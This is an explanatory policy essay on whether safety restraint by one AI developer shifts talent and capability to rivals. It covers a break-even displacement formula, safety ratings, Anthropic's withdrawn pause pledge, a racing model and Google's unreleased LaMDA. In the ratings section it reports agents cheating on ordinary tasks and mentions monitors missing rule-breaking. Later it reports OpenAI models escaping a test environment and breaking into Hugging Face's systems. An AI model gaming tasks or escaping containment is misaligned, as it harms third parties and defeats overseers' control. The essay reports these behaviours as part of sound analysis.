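# Does safety-motivated restraint by one AI developer shift talent and capability to less careful rivals?

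## The claim and how to test it

AI developers sometimes limit their own work for safety, for example by holding back a finished model, turning down a military customer, or promising to stop training if a system crosses some threshold of danger. Governments put similar limits on the companies in their territory. Restraint here means any limit that a developer or jurisdiction places on its own research, products or customers, wholly or partly for safety. It is unilateral when no rival has made a matching commitment. The usual objection to unilateral restraint is that a competitor, possibly a less careful one, will pick up the customers, hire the researchers and take the technical lead.

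The objection has considerable influence on what companies will promise. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories thought no lab could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure", and that American labs and policymakers feared letting China take the lead. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing their competitors' actions.

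In the strong form of the claim, restraint only moves work to less careful developers, and the world ends up no safer or even less safe. In the weak form, some of the work moves and part of the benefit is lost. Only the strong form is a reason to give up restraint. The weak form, which is hard to deny in any competitive industry, is a reason to expect less from restraint or to design it better.

Much also depends on the kind of restraint. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused the writer Scott Alexander of arguing against a pause that nobody sensible would propose. In Irving's version, a lab stops its frontier training runs on its own terms, moves the staff to product work and alignment (research on making models behave as intended) instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody follows. Such a lab could still lose ground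 to its rivals, but only during the pause.

### Four channels

Displacement happens when activity that restraint has stopped reappears elsewhere. In AI, it can happen through people, customers and contracts, investment, and technical lead. These four don't necessarily move together, because different people make the decisions in each.

When a lab refuses to sell something, customers who wanted exactly that must go elsewhere or do without. Its researchers choose an employer on other grounds, including pay, colleagues and whether the work seems right, and may like the lab better for having refused. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies' safety policies, cites research suggesting that AI companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring. Investors may focus on the lost revenue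 or on the reduced risk of lawsuits. Withholding a model could either shrink or protect a lab's technical lead, because the lab gives up practice with real users but also gives its rivals less to copy.

In a dispute in February 2026, the channels pointed in different directions. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over military work on which Anthropic had set limits, while more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic. Signing a letter is far from changing employers, but a count of contracts alone would have missed this support, so a figure for one channel can't be used as a measure of the others.

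### The break-even rule

The displacement rate, *d*, is the share of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere, from 0 if none does to 1 if all does. The idea comes from environmental economics, where displacement is called leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that make companies pay for their greenhouse gas emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage rates ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fall outside the regulated area, which can happen when cleaner technology spreads beyond it.

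To see when displacement defeats the purpose of restraint, suppose that a careful developer gives up an amount of activity *A*, and that each unit of it carried an expected harm of *r*₁. Total harm falls by *A·r*₁. A rival then takes up the share *d* of that activity, at an expected harm of *r*₂ per unit, which adds *d·A·r*₂. The net change in risk is

*A*(*d·r*₂ − *r*₁).

Restraint lowers total risk when this is negative, that is, when

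*d* < *r*₁/*r*₂.

The amount the developer gives up, *A*, affects the size of the net reduction in risk but not its sign, which depends only on the fraction that moves to rivals, *d*, and how much riskier those rivals are, *r*₂/*r*₁. Dividing the net reduction by the intended one, *A·r*₁, gives the share of the benefit that remains, 1 − *d·r*₂/*r*₁. The weak claim holds when this share is between zero and one, and the strong claim holds when it is zero or less.

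Research on British banks has found a *d* of roughly 1/3. At that value, two thirds of the benefit of restraint remains if the rival is exactly as risky as the developer that held back, one third remains if the rival is twice as risky, and none remains if it is three times as risky. Restraint backfires only if the rival is riskier still. If *d* is 0.9, near the top of the modelled range for carbon, restraint backfires even if the rival is just 12% riskier. The strong claim therefore requires either nearly complete displacement or a very large gap in carefulness, and anyone who makes it should say which they are assuming.

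The leakage rate also varies with coverage, the share of all relevant actors bound by the same limit. Chen and colleagues found that with another ten percentage points of world emissions inside a scheme, the modelled rate was about 4.7 points lower. The exact slope calls for some caution because it comes from models, but the direction makes sense, since each actor that joins leaves one fewer place for the work to go. We would therefore expect leakage to be highest when a single lab acts alone.

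The rule also has no term for imitation. If rivals respond to one developer's restraint by cutting back too, the effective displacement rate drops, possibly below zero. There is some sign of this, at least in companies' statements. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on September 12, 2026. Two months earlier, however, the Future of Life Institute had found that every such call from a company depended on others stopping at the same time, under identical and verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to going first. Irving doubts that such conditional promises are easier to get than an actual pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

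The rule also leaves out political effects. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown. He was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and warned against letting authoritarian states build AI first. If Lifland is right, a pause could show a high displacement rate for some months and still be worth it for the agreement that followed. If Amodei is right, nothing would offset that displacement. Applying the rule can't settle their disagreement, which is about how a government will react.

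Finally, the rule assumes that risks add up, which is not true of all risks. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, concluded in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the least secure models people can access. Where this holds, withdrawing a well-guarded model removes little risk, whatever the value of *d*, as long as a poorly guarded model of similar ability stays on the market.

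### Why before and after is not enough

Measuring *d* is difficult. In AI, comparing a rival before and after the restraint and attributing the difference to displacement will nearly always overestimate *d*, because nearly everything in the industry has been growing, including users, staff, revenue and capability. A rival that gained customers after another lab held back might well have gained most of them anyway.

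Suppose a lab withdraws a product with 100,000 users, and over the next six months a rival's product grows from 400,000 users to 500,000. Comparing the rival's users before and after gives *d* = 1, which would make the withdrawal a mistake if the rival were even slightly riskier. But if similar products in a market the withdrawal did not affect grew by 20% over the same six months, the rival would probably have reached 480,000 users anyway. Only 20,000 of its new users could then be attributed to the withdrawal, so *d* would be 0.2, and the rival would have to be more than five times as risky for the withdrawal to do harm.

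The untouched market is the comparison group, used to estimate what would have happened without the restraint. It has to be similar enough to the rival that both would have grown at the same pace without the restraint, and the displaced activity must not move into it. The second condition is easy to break. For example, a researcher who compares the lab that held back with the rival that took its customers counts those customers twice, once as the lab's loss and once as the rival's gain.

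Poor comparisons are common even in a mature literature. Chen and colleagues began with 38 studies of what happened under real emissions schemes and excluded 15 for problems such as badly chosen control groups, confounding factors or unclear reporting. Good comparisons are harder to find in AI because there are only a handful of frontier labs (the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability), they all compete with one another, and several things usually change in the same month. Often the best available evidence is that a particular contract, team or product moved from one company to another. That can show that something moved, but not whether the rival would have found another team or built the same product anyway.

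### Which labs are less careful?

The other half of the rule, the ratio *r*₂/*r*₁, compares the expected harm per unit of activity at two companies. Nobody has measured that harm, but a growing number of independent ratings each measure something related to it.

The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

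These grades are contested. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify a model), because businesses that use these models can add their own safety controls. Axios also noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute concedes that it relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and cannot verify their claims. Four of the nine companies did not return its survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a company's failure to respond.

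Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the written policies of twelve companies for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) again led, but Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, the reverse of the institute's order. They explain that Meta's policy contains more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies on discretionary phrasing. A company may not follow its written commitments, and they note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety documentation, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

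Other raters test a company's models instead of assessing the company. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The companies' order changes again on this measure, as the table shows. The figures for Anthropic and xAI are Gray Swan's, as reported by InternetUA (2026).

| Developer | Future of Life Institute score (0 to 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, policy score | Gray Swan, runs with cheating |
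|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

It is hard even to call a whole company careful, because its models can behave very differently. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times the rate of Gemini 4 Neon. Cheating is also hard to count. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor in its own tests of rule-breaking and treats the results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. Measuring a different behaviour would also produce a different table. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis launched an index in December that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and marks them down for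 refusing harmless ones, so a developer can lose points for being too cautious.

The institute's grades and the policy scores rank companies, but they can't be used in the break-even rule because a company with half the grade does not cause twice the harm. Cheating rates can be compared as ratios, and using them in the rule shows how much the result depends on which rival gets the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that harm were proportional to cheating and that Anthropic were the one holding back. If the work went to xAI, restraint would backfire once more than 8% of it moved. If it went to Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the threshold would be 51%. If it went to OpenAI, restraint would lower total risk even if all of it moved, although the institute and SaferAI both rank OpenAI below Anthropic.

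## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, mainly because it accepted the strong form of the displacement claim. It argued that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

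### The 2023 pledge

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. Each level required its own safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training, or delay release, whenever it could build stronger models before it could put the matching safeguards in place. It placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.

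Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a better test and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down its weights at once and consider deleting them.

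The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during a pause, so the company would have put its technical lead at risk well before it lost many customers.

To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would judge the danger of its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

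The second version of Anthropic's policy soon widened that exception. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, it let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, while the opening lines of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took the pledge to be unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

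The pledge never led to a pause. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models were below level 3, it had the level 3 safeguards ready and switched them on.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first group. It moved some of the more demanding ones, including security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into the second and said it could not commit to those on its own. In place of the pause, it promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

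Anthropic can now also justify a risky model partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, a comparison it had ruled out in 2023. If it does, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors.

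What remains of the pause is in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
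| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Any close competitor releases Anthropic from the first commitment, and a single careless one releases it from the second. The gap is deliberate, because the displacement argument is about this kind of race, but such a race may also be the most likely situation. If xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, came close to building such a model, Anthropic would probably have no duty to wait.

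By July, Anthropic had made four further revisions, none of which restored the pledge. In April, it added that it could still pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the addition only states an intention and doesn't specify what would trigger a pause. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

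The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), matters more for the appendix because it changed the threshold for "highly capable" models. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The threshold is now met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic would not count a case where AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. The appendix's two promises to delay don't apply until a model reaches this threshold.

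### The company's argument

Anthropic argues that society's risk depends on all AI developers together. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The one that paused also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence what happens there. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

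The first step is hard to dispute. The rest depends on how far ahead Anthropic was, how long a pause would last, how much faster its rivals would go, and how much more dangerous they were, none of which Anthropic estimated. A pause backfires only if rivals take over more of the abandoned work than the break-even rule allows, or if Anthropic's presence at the frontier itself prevents a lot of harm. Anthropic clearly believes that its presence does, but a company can't easily judge this about itself.

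When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons, some of which would apply even without competitors. Its tests had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had also shown little interest in AI safety rules, and some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very costly pause.

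At first they were unhappy that Anthropic had withdrawn the pledge, because they thought this made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would probably not honour.

Anthropic returned to the subject on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*, where Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. They wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also need rules for when the pause starts and ends, and someone to judge disputes. A lab that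 cheated could take the lead, and cheating would be hard to detect because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

They wrote that a pause by one lab alone could begin immediately but "accomplishes much less", since it would change which lab led without starting a wider public discussion. This is closer to the weak form of the claim than the February policy's argument is, although they also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

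Anthropic also has a commercial interest in arguing against pausing alone. Nolan noted that the June statement came a week after the company filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, at a valuation of $965 billion, and that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype. The argument could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want figures that support it.

### Would the researchers leave?

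Anthropic's argument is mainly about the technical lead. A forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, makes a related argument about people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match humans at most intellectual work.) The post predicts that a sudden pause would leave the people who train the most capable models with little to do. These employees tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they can rally colleagues against the pause. They also know things that would help a competitor.

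A lab that expects to lose staff by pausing has a strong reason never to pause, and if it pauses anyway, it will lose them to labs that don't. The author also worries that the departing staff would help more companies reach dangerous levels of capability, each of which could miss the warning signs.

The post's precedent is the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days. The revolt showed how much power the staff had, but they were defending a popular leader, not objecting to a safety measure, and they stayed once he was back. It is therefore weak evidence about what researchers would do in a pause.

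No frontier lab has ever fully paused, so the prediction that staff would leave a lab that did is untested. OpenAI has paused part of its work and shelved a model, but its researchers still had other frontier models to work on. Staff may also leave a lab that breaks a safety promise, as a resignation linked to Anthropic's change of policy suggests.

The author thinks labs could reduce the losses by planning ahead. They could warn staff early, perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause. They could also keep a current plan of who would do what, and offer unhappy employees paid leave, for years if necessary. One reader suggested paying people mainly in money that would keep its value, since shares in future profits would be worth far less once a company stopped improving its models. Another pointed out that software companies reorganise large teams all the time. The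 people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before, and only relatively few researchers would need new projects.

A more sceptical reader replied that paying researchers to stay would keep their skills scarce only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned them, and that AI might eventually replace the missing people anyway. By May 2026, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and Favaro and Clark thought that people's remaining advantage lay in choosing problems and judging results. If they are right, a rival would gain less than before from hiring a paused lab's engineers, but could still gain a lot from hiring a few senior researchers. A rich company could probably afford to pay a few people to stay, though they may want something other than money.

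### Copying, persuading and coming back

Rivals might copy a pause, although the displacement argument assumes they would ignore or exploit it. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and to some extent it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. But a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping a training run. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, which makes it doubtful that either would follow the other in pausing.

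Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund fear that other labs will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing the new kinds of reports that Anthropic added. If they do, withdrawing the pledge will have raised the risk from rivals, an effect that Anthropic's argument leaves out.

Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal to governments that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. Stopping is expensive, so it is more convincing than a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model. Favaro and Clark, by contrast, don't expect a pause by one company to start the discussion they want. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests gives their view some support, because a government might conclude that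 a company that stopped without clear evidence of danger had overreacted. But Anthropic had not persuaded the US government by continuing development either. It admitted in February that talk of AI safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level.

The case for a lone pause is stronger if the pause is short. Under Irving's proposal, the lab would move its staff to other work and resume if no other lab paused, which limits what it can lose. Whether it can withstand that loss depends on how far ahead it was before the pause.

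### What a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the value of a lead in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

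Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore overtake only if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if

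*s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if that is lower, without provoking the follower. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level can reach 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it can reach 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the lead is only 0.15, the chances of disaster in these two cases rise to 85% and 70%. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger can increase when the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

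In the model, a lead reduces risk only when the leader uses it to take precautions, and a pause is one way to do so. The model seems to support Anthropic because a lab with no lead has no room for safety, but a leader that never slows down is no safer for being ahead. The first commitment in Anthropic's appendix follows much the same logic, as the company would delay for as long as it had a significant lead and no longer.

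The model makes strong assumptions. There is one race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter, so the AI systems that the losers build do no harm. All teams understand the danger equally well. They choose their precautions once and at the same time, so no team can pause, see what the others do, and resume. Each team's capability is fixed, so researchers can't move between teams, and there is no government to persuade. The model therefore can't settle the disputes about staff, copying or politics.

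A pause would erode a lab's lead faster if departing researchers sped up its rival. Suppose the lab leads by six months and pauses for three, and the departures make the rival 20% faster from the first day. During the pause, the rival makes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 months of progress, which cuts the lead to 2.4 months. A five-month pause would eliminate the lead, since 5 × 1.2 = 6. Without the departures, the lab would still be three months ahead after a three-month pause, and it would take a six-month pause to eliminate its lead.

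In this example, the departures account for only 0.6 of the 3.6 months lost. To wipe out a six-month lead during a three-month pause, they would have to double the rival's speed. The larger loss comes later, because people who have moved may not return when the pause ends. If the rival stays 20% faster, the remaining 2.4 months of lead will be gone a year after the lab resumes. If the lab is also 10% slower without them, the lead will be gone in eight months. A short pause therefore has a limited effect on the lead only if few people leave or most of them come back.

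The starting lead matters even more. With a lead of one month instead of six, the lab would fall behind after about 25 days. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a rival would gain from a paused lab's staff.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since a lone pause is risky for the lab that makes it, companies have turned to promises that depend on what others do. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to do more if its rivals are careful. OpenAI, by contrast, said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

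A clause like OpenAI's protects a lab from being put at a disadvantage by its own caution, but it also means that one careless release can loosen safeguards at other labs. In the break-even rule, looser safeguards would raise *r*₁, the careful developer's own risk. Promises like Anthropic's face the problem Irving raised, that evidence about rivals is ambiguous. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

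Companies also decide for themselves whether they have reached the limits they set. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it has better controls. In July 2026, it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, but it deactivated the unreleased model involved.

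The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, soon after that disclosure. Its signatories asked Washington to help create the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing. He said they wanted the option of pausing later, with a third party to back it up.

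The letter's signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. If people this senior want the means to slow the whole field, a pause that bound every lab might meet less resistance from staff than the forum post predicts, and it would leave researchers with fewer places to go. But supporting a joint slowdown doesn't yet require researchers to give anything up, so the letter doesn't show how many would stay at a lab that paused alone.

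## Google's unreleased chatbots and the founding of Character.AI

Google has lost researchers by holding back a product, though no frontier lab has yet lost any to a full pause. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas quit Google in late 2021, frustrated that it would not release a chatbot they had built, and founded Character.AI to make their own. Families later sued the start-up over teenagers' suicides. The case seems to fit the strong form of the displacement claim, since the researchers whose chatbot Google held back then built one at a company that took fewer precautions.

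### Meena and LaMDA

De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. In a 2023 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, Shazeer recalled that De Freitas had few staff, recruited colleagues to help in the fifth of their working week that Google let them spend on their own ideas, and asked them for their spare computing time. Shazeer, who had co-invented the transformer (the design behind most current language models), later joined him. They gave the chatbot more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA.

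The fullest account of what happened next is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020, and the team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said their reason was that it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, a military drone contract.

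Shazeer and De Freitas kept asking Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, and they looked for ways to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demo. The public saw only two recorded conversations, which chief executive Sundar Pichai played at Google's annual conference in May 2021. In them, LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. When the two researchers prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it.

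Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it fired after he claimed the chatbot was sentient. He said Google dropped the plan when his claims began to cause controversy inside the company. That August, Google gave consumers a limited version through an experimental app.

### Why Google refused

Google told the Journal that it had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years", and that a research prototype was far from a product that people could safely use every day. When it announced LaMDA in 2021, Google had already warned that people could misuse the model and that it could amplify biased, hateful or misleading information (Fortune, 2023).

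Google also feared bad publicity. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in less than a day after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Some Google employees believed that fear of bad publicity was the real reason the company never turned its best models into products, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small start-up did, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

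A third possible reason was search advertising, which brought in most of the $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company reported for 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it may make Google liable if the answer is harmful. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* reports that Shazeer had written a memo predicting that Meena could replace the search engine and earn trillions of dollars. Executives could have seen that prediction as a threat to advertising revenue just as easily as an opportunity.

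These motives are hard to separate, because a chatbot that harmed people would also have damaged Google's reputation and, through it, the advertising business. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provides a rough test, because it gave Google more to lose by waiting but didn't make LaMDA any safer. Google relaxed its standards within weeks. A more charitable explanation is that holding back protects fewer people once a rival has released something similar, much as Anthropic argued in 2026. But the internal discussions that journalists have described were mostly about catching up. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. The speed of the reversal suggests that she was largely right.

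Withholding a product for mixed motives still counts as restraint, and another company can build the product whatever the reason for withholding it. But the motive may affect how many people leave. Researchers who think their employer is protecting its brand have less reason to stay than those who agree that the product is dangerous.

### Other researchers who left

Shazeer and De Freitas were among many researchers who left Google. *Transformers*, the Financial Times' 2023 history of the paper that introduced the transformer, found that all eight of the paper's authors had left. Several of them founded companies to build language models, as did other Google researchers.

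| Start-up | Founders from Google | Reason they gave for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere (2019) | Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst | Google was not putting language models into its products (Gomez) |
| Character.AI (2021) | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | Google would not release their chatbot |
| Adept (2022), then Essential AI | Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar | Google focused on existing products and moved slowly |
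| Inflection AI (2022) | Mustafa Suleyman | Google would not launch LaMDA |

The Washington Post also listed Inworld AI, and Neeva, a search company run by a former Google executive.

Only the founders of Character.AI and Inflection clearly blamed Google's caution. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half of his colleagues had insisted that LaMDA would never be safe and would undermine the search business. He said he left because "we couldn't ship it". Parmar, by contrast, told Fortune (2022) that Google organised its AI research to improve existing products, while Adept could create new ones, so Google might have lost her even if it had been less cautious.

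Two of Shazeer's co-authors on the transformer paper left Google for work that had little to do with chatbots. Illia Polosukhin founded a company that now works on blockchain payments, and Jakob Uszkoreit founded one that designs biological molecules. Since so many people left for other reasons, Shazeer might well have left even if Google had released LaMDA.

Money was one attraction. Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion by March 2023 without any revenue, and its founders could hardly have earned as much from a chatbot they built as employees. But Shazeer had first joined Google in 2000 and spent most of the next two decades there, so equity doesn't easily explain why he left in 2021. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he gave two other reasons. He thought large companies faced "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun, and he wanted to show that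 language models were valuable enough for someone to spend billions of dollars on them. Google's refusal was an obstacle to both, so it probably affected at least the timing of his departure.

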